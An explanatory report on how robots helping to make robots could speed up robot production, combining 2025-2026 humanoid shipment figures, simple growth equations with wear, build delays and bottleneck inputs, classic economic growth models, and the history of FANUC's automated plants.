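# Robots building robots: how automated production could speed up the supply of robots

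## What it means for robots to build robots

When robots build robots, a factory can use its own products as workers. Robot arms already help to make other robot arms, and since 2025 some makers of humanoids have put their own machines to work in their plants. Forecasters care about this because labour is one of the limits on how fast an industry can grow. Unlike cars, robots might add to the labour available to the factory that makes them. If robots came to do most of the work that goes into each new robot, their number could grow faster than the supply of human workers alone would allow.

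A robot arm is an industrial machine made of a chain of stiff segments, with a motor at each joint and a tool, such as a gripper or a welding torch, at the end. It is usually bolted to the floor or a bench, and engineers set it up for one task, with the parts arriving in the same place every time. A humanoid is a mobile robot with two arms and a roughly human shape that moves on legs or wheels. It is designed to work in places built for people, using the existing benches, doors and tools. Humanoids figure heavily in this discussion because a sufficiently capable one could take over a person's place on an existing line, whereas an arm needs a workstation designed around it. Present humanoids are a long way from being able to replace a person in most jobs.

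### What a humanoid consists of

Much of the mechanical work in a humanoid goes into its actuators, the units that move the joints. Each actuator combines a motor, gearing, a sensor and control electronics. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so most joints also need a precision reducer, a compact gearbox that makes the motion slow, strong and exact. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, puts the number of reducers in a typical humanoid at 20 to 40, depending on the design. Planetary gearboxes carry the heavy loads at joints such as the thighs, cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and flat strain wave gears fit into wrists and fingers. Where a limb needs a straight push, a precision screw converts the motor's rotation into linear motion.

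The rest of the machine handles sensing, computing and power. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, torque sensors measure the load on it, cameras provide vision, and small chips measure tilt and acceleration. A battery supplies power, and an onboard computer runs the control software. Hands vary more than any other part. Some robots use simple grippers, while Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has roughly 50 actuators per hand, according to Denain and Rivière. They estimate that if much of the industry adopted similar hands, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

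Work on a humanoid robot starts long before final assembly. People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) describes part of the supply chain in China. Shougang Zhixin, a steel company in Hebei province, makes electrical steel, the magnetic sheet used in motors, and its version for humanoids is 0.2 millimetres thick. One of its engineers says a typical robot has 40 to 50 motors, and its chief technician estimates that 10,000 humanoids take about 100 tonnes of the steel, or 10 kilograms each. Other firms turn materials like this into motors, gears, bearings, circuit boards and battery cells. In a Shanghai garment workshop, a worker sews the padded suits that protect a robot's joints when it falls.

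Assembly comes next. At the DF Primo plant in Foshan, in southern China, a storage system weighs and counts the parts that workers take out, down to a single screw or washer, and driverless carts bring them to the workstations. Technicians and automated equipment assemble the arms, legs, torso and head at separate stations at the same time. Wiring and sensor calibration also happen in parallel. Technicians then test each robot, for example by pushing it firmly to see whether it keeps its balance. Calibration takes more effort than an outsider might expect. Li Deping of Jinan University told People's Daily Online that the industry has no common standards for components, so every model needs its own settings for motion and force.

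### Three meanings of the phrase

"Robots building robots" can describe three different situations. The most modest is partial automation, in which machines do some of the tasks in a robot plant and people do the rest. DF Primo, which has both driverless carts and technicians, is one example. Another is a plant where a humanoid carries boxes of parts to the people who assemble more humanoids.

A nearly unmanned plant goes further, with machines doing almost all the work inside one building and people coming in for maintenance, repairs and changes of product. Such a plant can still depend on a great deal of human labour, because people elsewhere make the motors and gears, build the machine tools, drive the trucks and mine the ore. A robot's embodied labour is the total hours of human work needed to produce it, from mining to the final test. Automating the assembly hall removes only the hours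 that people worked there.

The most ambitious meaning is a self-reproducing industry, in which robots and other machines do all of that work, including building new factories and making everything that goes into them. This would have to be true of the whole supply chain, so no single factory could demonstrate it. Human labour would no longer limit the industry's growth, though energy, materials, land and time still would.

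Reports that a company's robots are "building themselves" generally describe partial automation, but readers can easily draw conclusions from them that hold only for a self-reproducing industry. A plant can automate half its assembly tasks with almost no effect on the industry's growth if assembly was a small share of the labour that goes into a robot and its parts, or if a shortage of gearboxes was already limiting the plant's output.

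### The production loop

The production loop is a feedback loop in which robots help make more robots. It has four links, and robots could strengthen each one separately.

- **Assembly.** Robots put together, wire, calibrate and test other robots.
- **Components.** Robots help to make the motors, reducers, screws, sensors and batteries that an assembly plant buys in.
- **Factory construction.** Robots help to put up buildings and install production lines, which raises the number of robots that the industry can make in a year.
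- **Training data.** Robots record examples of physical work, and developers use the recordings to train the software that controls robots. Often a person steers the machine from a distance while it records, a method called teleoperation.

The loop starts with the robot stock, the number of working robots at a given time. Some of these robots work in the robot industry. Their labour goes into making components and assembling robots, which produces finished robots within days or weeks, or into building factories, which adds capacity only after months or years. The new robots join the stock and some of them also work in the robot industry, so the next round begins with more labour than the last. Training data can widen the range of tasks each robot can do, and so increase the share of embodied labour that robots can take over, without adding robots.

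Robots can speed up their own production only if the new robots are good enough to do the work and enough of them go back into the industry that made them. A humanoid that dances in a theme park adds to the stock of robots but doesn't help build more. The number of robots made in a year is therefore a poor guide to the strength of this loop unless one also knows what kind of robots they are and where they go.

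### How many robots the industry makes

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 570,000 robot arms and about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. On the trend from 2022 to 2025, yearly production of robot arms doubles about every eight years, growing around 9 percent a year. Arms are a mature product, bought mostly by electronics and car makers. Yearly production of humanoids doubles every six months, which means it quadruples each year.

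Denain and Rivière do not trust the humanoid trend, which would give about 75 million humanoids in 2031 if extended naively. The trend starts from a tiny base, and going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, since the machines can do little useful work so far, and that kind of demand is a poor guide to what would happen if they could do more. Still, Denain and Rivière do not dismiss the trend, because the number of humanoids is growing faster than many products did at a comparable stage, and their makers have barely begun to invest in highly automated production lines.

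Even the size of the base is uncertain. CGTN (2026) reported that the market research firm IDC counted around 18,000 humanoids for 2025, while TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) gives about 13,000 from the rival firm Omdia. Counts for individual companies also differ. Omdia credited the Chinese maker Unitree with 4,200 humanoids for the year, but Unitree announced more than 5,500.

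The figures for 2026 are higher but still disagree. *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树* (胡, 2026) gives two counts of worldwide shipments in the first half of the year, nearly 25,000 from IDC and about 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000. A Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). Different definitions of a humanoid probably explain some of the disagreement, but they are unlikely to explain a twofold gap.

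DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reported the newest count, from Counterpoint, on 4 December. It put shipments at more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. The nine-month figure is already more than twice the 2025 total, whether estimated by Epoch AI, IDC or Omdia. Growth has also continued at a similar rate. Counterpoint's figure for the first half was nearly four times that of a year earlier, which matches Epoch AI's six-month doubling time almost exactly, and IDC's reported rise of 432 percent implies that production doubles in about five months.

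Many of these machines are small, however, and the headline totals count them together with full-size ones. The Chinese company AgiBot led IDC's ranking for 2025 with about 5,200 humanoids, of which only 1,300 were full-size. Across the industry, full-size machines brought in 41.6 percent of revenue that year, and since they cost more, their share of units must have been lower. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* that IDC's average price fell from around $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 a year later.

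Consumer models will pull the average price down further. PrimeBOT, a subsidiary of a company that AgiBot controls, launched two on 20 September 2026, mainly for companionship and education at home. They start at 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), a tenth of the industry's average price. PrimeBOT had made 5,000 robots by 25 October and 10,000 by 8 November, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Swancor Hits Limit Up as Robot Output Reaches 10,000 Units* (2026). Deliveries began on 1 October, according to Zhang's *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (2026), so the third-quarter count can include few, if any, of these robots. They may make the fourth-quarter count jump, though they have almost nothing to do with factory work.

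Deliveries of full-size humanoids are much smaller. UBTECH, whose Walker S humanoids go mainly to car and electronics plants, delivered roughly a thousand humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026). The company has raised its 2026 target for Walker S deliveries from between 2,000 and 3,000 to 5,000.

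According to the same Counterpoint figures, entertainment, education, research and data collection accounted for more than 60 percent of first-half shipments, guiding and shop work for about 19 percent, manufacturing for 13 percent and warehousing for 5 percent. Data collection, part of the largest group, is connected to the production loop through the training data it produces. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), a summary of IDC's report, names government data-collection centres, which exist to produce this data, as an important destination.

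Manufacturing's 13 percent comes to about 2,900 robots. According to MERICS's *UBTech*, UBTECH said in January 2026 that its latest Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker; the company hopes to reach 80 percent by 2027. If all 2,900 robots worked at half a person's pace, which is a generous assumption, they would add the labour of about 1,400 people working the same hours, spread across factories of every kind, only a fraction of which make robots or robot parts.

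Denain and Rivière leave the loop out of their forecast of robot production because they think it would "eventually become crucial" only once a large number of capable robots are already at work, and their forecast covers the years before that. They assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and they expect robots to shorten the timelines only "after the first few waves of production".

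## The arithmetic of the production loop

Robots noticeably speed up their own production only when they do a large amount of the industry's work compared with people. How many robots that takes depends on how much each one works, how well it works, and how much labour goes into a new one. A short equation connects these quantities. The examples use round numbers to show how the equation behaves, and these are not estimates for a real robot.

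### The labour equation

Suppose for now that labour is the only thing robot production needs, and that robot work can replace human work anywhere in the supply chain. The robot stock R then changes each year by

(H + f·e·u·R) / h − d·R

where

- H is the number of hours people work each year in the whole robot supply chain,
- f is the share of the robot stock that makes robots, their parts or their factories,
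- e is a robot's efficiency, the work it does in an hour as a fraction of what a person does,
- u is the number of hours a robot works in a year,
- h is the embodied labour of one new robot, in human hours, and
- d is the share of the stock that wears out each year.

The expression in brackets is all the labour available, counted in human hours. Dividing it by h gives the number of new robots, and the last term subtracts the worn-out ones.

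To see what robots could do by themselves, set H to zero. The stock then grows at the rate

g = f·e·u / h − d

and doubles every 0.69/g years, 0.69 being the natural logarithm of 2.

A robot that works half as fast as a person (e = 0.5) for 5,000 hours a year, or nearly 14 hours a day, does as much in a year as a person would in 2,500 hours. Suppose each new robot takes 1,000 hours of human labour to make, and a fifth of the stock wears out every year. If a tenth of the robots make robots, the stock grows at 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, or 5 percent a year, and doubles in about 14 years. If half of them do, it grows at 1.25 − 0.2 = 1.05, or 105 percent a year, and doubles in about 8 months.

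Putting five times as many robots to work in the industry therefore makes the stock double about twenty times as fast. This is because 8 percent of the stock in this example has to build replacements for robots that wear out, so at f = 0.1 only the other 2 percent produces growth.

The result is just as sensitive to embodied labour, as these doubling times of the robot stock show (e, u and d as before, no human labour):

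| Embodied labour h | f = 0.1 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 2.3 years | 10 months | 3.6 months |
| 1,000 hours | 14 years | 2.3 years | 8 months |
| 2,000 hours | stock shrinks | 14 years | 1.6 years |

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast self-replicating industry could grow, gives a simpler rule. With constant technology, the robot stock grows at a constant rate, and if robots become twice as easy to make, that rate doubles. The rule leaves out wear. When wear is included, halving h from 1,000 to 500 hours slightly more than doubles the growth rate at f = 0.5 and raises it sixfold at f = 0.1, from 5 to 30 percent a year. Learning curves, the fall in unit cost as an industry gains experience, are one reason to expect h to come down.

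### When robots match human labour

In the early years, people do most of the work. Suppose the supply chain employs 100,000 people for 2,000 hours a year each. Their 200 million hours are enough to make 200,000 robots a year. At f = 0.1, the average robot in the stock contributes the equivalent of 250 human hours a year to making robots, so robots do as much of this work as people when the stock reaches 800,000. At f = 0.5, they do so when it reaches 160,000.

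By comparison, 50,000 such robots would add only about 6 percent to the work of the 100,000 people at f = 0.1. Roughly that many humanoids were made in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 combined.

If the workforce stays the same and the industry starts with no robots, the stock of robots after t years is (H/h)·(exp(gt) − 1)/g. Without help from robots, people would build the stock up to about 450,000 after three years and 860,000 after ten. It would level off at a million, when robots wear out as fast as people can make them. If a tenth of the robots help build more, the stock reaches 650,000 after three years and 2.6 million after ten. If half of them help, it passes 4 million within three years.

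A production loop that would take 14 years to double the robot stock on its own can triple it within ten years if people keep building robots too. The loop helps even when robots can't build replacements as fast as they wear out. With h = 2,000 and f = 0.1, the stock would shrink without people, but with human help it levels off at 1.3 million robots, compared with 500,000 if robots did none of the work.

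*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that robot-driven industrial growth will start gradually because people will have to help build the first general-purpose robots. It adds that AI could shorten this phase by designing the robots and managing the people who build them. In the labour equation, better management would lower h, since the same workers would make more robots.

### The build delay

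The labour equation treats all work as producing robots immediately, but work on a new factory adds no robots until the factory is built. Forethought estimates that building one takes one to two years.

Let T be the build delay, and let a be the rate at which the stock would grow if there were no delay. (This is f·e·u/h from the labour equation, with wear left out to keep the algebra short.) The capacity that starts work today is the result of decisions made T years ago, when the stock was smaller. If the stock grows at the rate g, it was smaller by a factor of exp(−gT), so

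g = a·exp(−gT)

The unknown g stands on both sides because faster growth makes the old stock a smaller fraction of the present one. One can find it by trial and error, or with a standard function called Lambert's W, as g = W(aT)/T. The doubling times of the stock come out as follows:

| Build delay T | a = 1 per year | a = 5 per year |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.69 years | 0.14 years |
| 6 months | 0.99 years | 0.36 years |
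| 12 months | 1.22 years | 0.52 years |
| 24 months | 1.63 years | 0.79 years |

At a = 1, cutting the delay from 12 months to 6 shortens the doubling time by only 19 percent, from 1.22 to 0.99 years. In a faster loop, at a = 5, the same cut shortens it by 31 percent. Delay also greatly reduces the benefit of extra labour. With a 12-month delay, five times as much robot labour makes the stock double only 2.3 times as fast.

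Very short doubling times are demanding for the same reason. If the stock of robots is to double every six months and a factory takes a year to build, the stock will quadruple before the factory opens. Each robot must then do four times as much work as it would without the delay.

Economists call this problem time-to-build, and *Retarded-advanced Differential Equation in Optimal Economic Growth Models* credits Jan Tinbergen and Michał Kalecki with the idea. In *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, Bambi (2008) analysed it for an economy whose output is proportional to its capital, which is close to the case here. He proved that such an economy has exactly one path of steady growth and approaches it in waves. A real robot industry might therefore overshoot and fall back several times before its growth settled near the smooth rate in the table.

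Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, are less worried about delay. In their model of the whole economy, firms use some of the economy's output to buy machine workers, and delays of a few years lower growth only slightly. Much of the disagreement comes from the growth rates being considered, since a delay matters more when growth is faster. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether growth could exceed 30 percent a year, and at a = 0.3 a 12-month delay lowers the growth rate only from 30 percent to 24. At a = 1 the same delay lowers it from 100 percent to 57. The delay in their model is also milder, because some of each investment takes effect immediately.

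Building factories also takes labour, and fast growth makes it harder to spread that labour over many robots. Forethought estimates that if an industry normally spreads the cost of its factories over ten years, doubling every 12 months makes the factory part of each robot's cost ten times as large. Suppose that factories account for 100 of the 1,000 hours in a robot when the industry spreads them over ten years. Without the extra factory work, the stock would double in 8 months at f = 0.5. Including that work raises h to nearly 1,700 hours and the doubling time to about 15 months, even with no build delay.

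### Speeding up part of a job

Robots could shorten the build delay itself, but only for the tasks they do. If they make a share p of a job go s times as fast, the job takes

(1 − p) + p/s

of its former time. Computer engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law. If robots do half the work of putting up a factory ten times as fast as people, the whole job takes 55 percent as long as before. Infinitely fast robots would only bring that down to 50 percent.

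Together, the two formulas imply that a large speedup in part of the job can have a much smaller effect on the doubling time of the robot stock. If half the job goes ten times as fast, a 12-month delay falls to 6.6 months. At a = 1, this reduces the doubling time from 1.22 to 1.01 years, or by 17 percent.

The rule holds for steps that follow one another. When steps run side by side, the slowest one determines the duration, and speeding up the others doesn't shorten it. Suppose the gear-grinding machines for a new plant take 14 months to arrive. If robots put up the building in 2 months instead of 10, the plant still won't open any sooner.

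Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find the same pattern in AI research. They consider a case where two processes are both necessary, their computing costs add up, and AI helps to improve only one of them. Progress then comes in a "growth spurt" that stalls once the other process accounts for nearly all of the cost.

### The scarcest input

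Robots need more than labour. When a product takes its inputs in fixed proportions, the largest possible output is

min(x₁/c₁, x₂/c₂, …)

where each x is the available amount of an input and each c is the amount that one unit of the product needs. Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief. Suppose each robot needs 30 precision reducers and 1,000 hours of labour, and the industry has 3 million reducers and 200 million hours. It can make 100,000 robots, at which point the reducers run out with half the labour unused. More labour, whether from people or robots, would add nothing, while 10 percent more reducers would mean 10 percent more robots.

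Human and robot labour may be needed in fixed proportions if there are tasks that robots cannot do. Suppose robots can do 900 of the 1,000 hours of work in a new robot, and people must do the other 100. If all 100,000 people move to those tasks, they can support the production of at most 2 million robots a year, ten times as many as they could make alone. In general, the ceiling is H/((1 − p)·h), where p is now the share of the work that robots can do.

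At f = 0.5, the industry in the example would hit this ceiling after about two years, with a stock of about 1.4 million robots. Growth follows the labour equation until then, after which yearly production stays flat however many robots are added. The industry can raise the ceiling only by hiring people, making them more productive, or automating more of what they still do. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the ceiling, and raising it to 0.99 multiplies it by ten.

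Fixed proportions are an extreme case, since more of one task can often make up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily this happens. It is 0 when proportions are fixed, and once it reaches 1, no single task is essential. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another study of AI research, gives a ceiling on output for the cases in between. With human labour L and a share α of tasks that machines can do, output cannot exceed L·(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), even with unlimited machine labour. For α = 0.9, the ceiling is 10 times the output of people alone at σ = 0 (the same as in the robot example), 27 times at σ = 0.3 and 100 times at σ = 0.5.

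### Goods that make goods

The economic theory of industries whose products make more of the same products dates back to at least 1932, when the mathematician John von Neumann presented a version at Princeton. It appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945).

Von Neumann's economy has a list of goods and a list of processes, each of which uses up some goods and produces others in one unit of time. Processes may be circular, with one good helping to make a second that helps to make the first. He looked for a state in which the whole economy expands by the same factor α in each period and keeps its proportions. For that to be possible, the economy must produce at least α times as much of every good as it uses up:

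α·Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ for every good j

Here xᵢ is how intensively the economy runs process i, aᵢⱼ is the amount of good j that the process uses, and bᵢⱼ is the amount it makes. As in the scarcest-input rule, the good with the lowest ratio of output to use limits α. Goods in surplus have a price of zero, and processes that would lose money are not run. Von Neumann proved that such a state always exists and that technology alone determines α. He also proved that α equals the interest factor, so an economy growing 5 percent per period has an interest rate of 5 percent.

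Von Neumann's framework has room for wear and build delays. A worn machine counts as a different good from a new one, and a long process becomes a chain of short ones with unfinished goods, such as a half-built factory, in between. The framework has no equivalent of f, because he assumed that the economy reinvests everything beyond the necessities of life. In the example with h = 1,000, a robot that only made robots would leave 0.8 + 2.5 = 3.3 robots after a year, the most the technology allows. With f = 0.5, the factor is only 2.05. Von Neumann also noted that α could be less than 1 if the processes were unproductive, in which case the stock would shrink.

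To isolate the effect of goods making goods, he assumed the economy could expand labour and natural resources without limit. A self-reproducing robot industry would make that assumption true only for labour.

Another classic model addresses the choice of f. Grigory Feldman worked it out in the Soviet Union in 1928, and Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis did so independently in India in 1953. They divided industry into a part that makes consumer goods and a part that makes capital goods, such as machine tools, which can make more capital goods. If a share λ of new capital goods goes back into the capital-goods industry, and each unit of capital there produces β units a year, the output of capital goods grows at the rate λβ. Raising λ yields fewer consumer goods at first and more later.

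Robot makers face the same trade-off, since every robot they keep for their own plants is one they cannot sell. In the example, an industry with f = 0.5 starts out with 50 percent of its robots working for customers, and one with f = 0.1 starts out with 90 percent. If robot labour is the only limit on production, the first industry catches up with the second after seven months and then pulls far ahead. A high f is the obvious choice only if robots can do all the work and no other input is scarce.

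Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy that reinvests its output in machine workers. They conclude that the economy could grow by more than 30 percent a year if a machine that does one person's work costs less than $150,000·s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. At s = 0.2 the limit is about $15,000, roughly their 2023 estimate of the computing cost of matching a human brain. That estimate excludes a robot body, whose cost they list as an open question. If a body that could do a person's work added $30,000, the economy would have to invest about 43 percent of its output, instead of 20 percent, to grow that fast.

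In all of these models, growth is steady as long as the technology stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues show that a loop accelerates by itself if a 1 percent larger stock raises the yearly addition to the stock by more than 1 percent, and peters out if the addition rises by less than 1 percent. Robots that only copy themselves are exactly at the boundary, because twice as many robots can make twice as many new ones. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues from this that a fully automated industry would probably accelerate, since robots would need to improve robot technology only a little for growth to speed up. It puts the odds at about 80 percent for robots that build chip factories and chips, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. However, a fixed input slows growth, so the argument holds only if no input is in short supply.

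Training data could be one source of such improvement. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, models an economy in which data make automation more productive. Accumulating data or capital alone can produce only finite growth in the model, but accumulating both can produce runaway growth. In the labour equation, this would correspond to an efficiency e that rises as the robot stock grows.

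### Tasks that resist automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the most detailed argument that the remaining human tasks will hold back growth. It models production as a set of essential tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, and calls the scarce tasks "weak links" because output cannot exceed what the scarcest one allows.

They first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks made up a share s of total cost, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software is 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely good software would make the country at most about 2 percent richer. They estimate that cognitive work makes up a third of the economy, and infinitely productive machines for all of it would raise output by just under a fifth.

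This formula gives much smaller gains than the ceiling in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If machines took over 90 percent of equally costly tasks, the formula would give a factor of 2.7, while the ceiling is 27. The tenfold gap comes entirely from whether the displaced workers move to the remaining tenth of the tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's exercise none of them do, while the ceiling requires all of them to. A robot industry would fall somewhere in between, because someone who used to wire robot arms can learn to inspect them fairly quickly but will take years to become a toolmaker.

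Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation produces new ideas that lead to more automation. If machines improve as they have in American business since 1950, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) raised the second figure to 13 percent. In that faster case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If they do, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at half a percent a year. In a working paper of the same title, Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

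History partly supports this. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) recounts Jones's point that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine and the internet. But none of those technologies could do all the work of making more of itself, so the record is weaker evidence about a technology that could.

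Critics of the argument mostly accept the mathematics and dispute how long the weak links will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model help with all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate kind of labour that grows through investment, but concedes that such changes are much easier to propose than to build into a model.

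Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that once general-purpose robots can do what a typical person can, human labour will stop being the weak link, and the elasticity that slows growth in Jones and Tonetti's model will no longer matter. Other limits, such as energy, would then constrain growth. Bayesian Investor expects such robots around 2030 and economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The timing is the weak part of this argument because it rests largely on the assumption that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones.

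Erdil and Besiroglu argue that even an economy with permanent bottlenecks could grow enormously before reaching them. In the robot example, yearly production rises tenfold before the tenth of the work that humans still do stops it from rising further. They consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI that can do most or all human work arrives.

The whole economy is also harder to automate than the robot industry. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. Robot production needs no kindergarten teachers, though it does need electricians, at least to build factories. As long as the industry is small, it can hire people away from the rest of the economy to do whatever its machines can't. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*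 (2025) shows that if just one essential physical task is impossible to automate, people will keep working at it no matter how much computing power the economy has.

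## Robot arms that make robot arms: four decades of evidence

The Japanese company FANUC began using its first robot arms in its own factories in 1974, three years before it started shipping them to customers, according to its company history. It also makes motors and electronic controllers for machine tools, so its plants have always been a natural place to use its products. No other production loop in which robot arms help make robot arms has run for as long. FANUC has usually earned high profits from it, but the supply of robot arms has grown slowly.

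### The 1981 plant

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace the ambition of robots building robots to a Japanese government study of 1973 to 1976. The study envisaged a factory that would need 10 people to do the work of about 750, and that could expand and eventually reproduce itself. The plant that FANUC opened near Mount Fuji in January 1981, at a cost of $38 million, was much less radical. Robots and numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal under computer control, made parts for other robots. According to Sun and Salamie's company profile *Fanuc Ltd*, 100 people maintained the robots and assembled the parts into finished products, in a factory that would otherwise have needed 500.

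In *Brother Robot*, a newspaper article from May 1981, Cooper quotes a company spokesman on how the plant worked. It had 30 robots and more than three times as many people. Production continued around the clock, but the staff came in for only eight hours a day. For the other sixteen, one employee watched the machines on video cameras.

Reports of the plant's output conflict. Cooper gives 350 robots a month, but in August 1983 The Christian Science Monitor reported that FANUC would soon double its production to about 185 a month, which implies it was then making roughly 90. If 100 people each worked 170 hours a month, each robot took about 50 hours of plant labour at 350 robots a month, or almost 190 hours at 90 a month. Both estimates overstate the plant labour per robot, since the plant also made other equipment, but neither includes the work of engineers or outside suppliers.

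FANUC expected the plant's yearly output to rise from $70 million to $300 million within five years while its staff only doubled, partly because it would install some of the robots it made. Freitas and Merkle repeat a claim that the plant failed economically and eventually closed. That claim is hard to reconcile with the doubling in 1983, or with Sun and Salamie's account of a highly automated FANUC plant that could make 1,000 robots a month by the early 1990s.

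Unattended machining soon became common among the most advanced manufacturers. *Japan builds factory with no workers*, a November 1981 newspaper report, describes a plant run by the machine-tool maker Yamazaki where 12 people covered two shifts and nobody was present from midnight to 8 a.m. By 1985 the company's American subsidiary, Mazak, was doing the same in Kentucky, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Employees Exit but Work Goes On*. Machining suits unattended operation because a robot can load identical blanks from a fixed position, and a machine that has a problem can switch itself off until morning.

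### From machining to assembly

Assembly was harder to automate, and FANUC began with motors. *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) reported that the company was using large numbers of robots to assemble them. According to Fortune's *Japan's Robot King Wins Again* (1987), the motor plant made 18,000 motors a month with 130 robots and 70 workers, where a conventional plant would have needed ten times as many workers. At 170 hours a month per worker, that comes to about 40 minutes of labour per motor, or four hours for the six motors in a typical arm.

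The robots could do this only because FANUC had redesigned the motors to have far fewer parts. It also redesigned the controller that regulates a motor's speed, cutting its parts from 1,070 to 573. Robots then assembled each controller in 6 minutes, a job that had previously taken 90.

Automating the assembly of the arms themselves took longer. In 1981, FANUC's chief executive, Seiuemon Inaba, said he dreamed of having a robot within four years that would help to assemble robots. In 1996, Sakakibara, Terada and Ban still described assembly as "far less automated than machining" in *An Innovative Automatic Assembly System Where a Two-armed Intelligent Robot Builds Mini Robots*. Their system, already at work in a FANUC factory, used a two-armed robot with force sensors and three-dimensional vision to build small robots. Freitas and Merkle report that a FANUC plant opened in 1998 with this system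 and another for assembling larger robots. They consider such robots self-replicating as long as someone supplies the parts.

Many accounts of "fully automated" production at FANUC go back to a plant that opened in 2002. Sun and Salamie use the phrase and say the plant could run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without interruption. FANUC's company history attributes the 720 hours to "robot cells", groups of machines tended by a robot. Freitas and Merkle describe these as machining cells and put the unattended period at 72 hours. Whichever number is right, the unattended work was making parts, which robots had already been doing at night in 1981.

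### What runs unattended today

FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* covers most of the steps in making an arm. Robots tend the die-casting machines, remove the castings and smooth their edges. In the press shop, they remove, inspect and measure the finished pieces. The machining factories, which cut parts for robots and machine tools, can run without people for long periods, including nights and weekends.

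In June 2024, FANUC merged two older machining plants into one building for motor parts. According to FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*, machines there do everything from supplying the metal to cleaning, inspecting and shipping the parts. They also do some of the set-up, such as changing the jaws that hold a part in a lathe. People still work in the building, and FANUC improved the ventilation to protect them from cutting-fluid mist.

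In the motor factories, robots fetch the parts, then assemble, test and pack the motors. FANUC calls this highly automated. For the amplifiers that feed power to the motors, it says robots do every step from mounting the circuit boards to the final test. Robots also do much of the complex assembly of controllers, and they wash, mask and paint the parts of the arm.

An automatic system carries each finished arm to a test area, where the arm runs continuously through automated tests before inspection and shipping. FANUC does not claim that robots assemble its arms without human help. In its machine-tool plants, people assemble spindles and other heavy parts with collaborative robots, which can work beside a person without a safety fence.

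"Fully automated" therefore fairly describes the amplifier lines and much of the machining, but not the whole process of making an arm. Even machines that do all the direct work need people nearby. *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots* (Yamafuji, 2009) describes visits to seven plants, where people still had to clear stoppages, often caused by parts that had jammed or arrived badly positioned. In *More Robots = More Jobs*, Anderson (2014) describes touring a FANUC factory where the only worker in sight seemed to be cleaning or lubricating the machines.

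### Capacity and output

The International Federation of Robotics reported that FANUC was making about 8,000 arms a month when it produced its 750,000th, during the recovery from the pandemic. It had capacity for 11,000 a month, so more than a quarter was idle. The company made its 500,000th arm in 2017 and its millionth in 2023, an average of around 7,000 a month.

More recently, FANUC's orders across all its products rose 37 percent in the first quarter of its 2026 financial year, to a record 281.9 billion yen, according to Chiang (2026) in *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook as costs and supply bottlenecks weigh on profits*.

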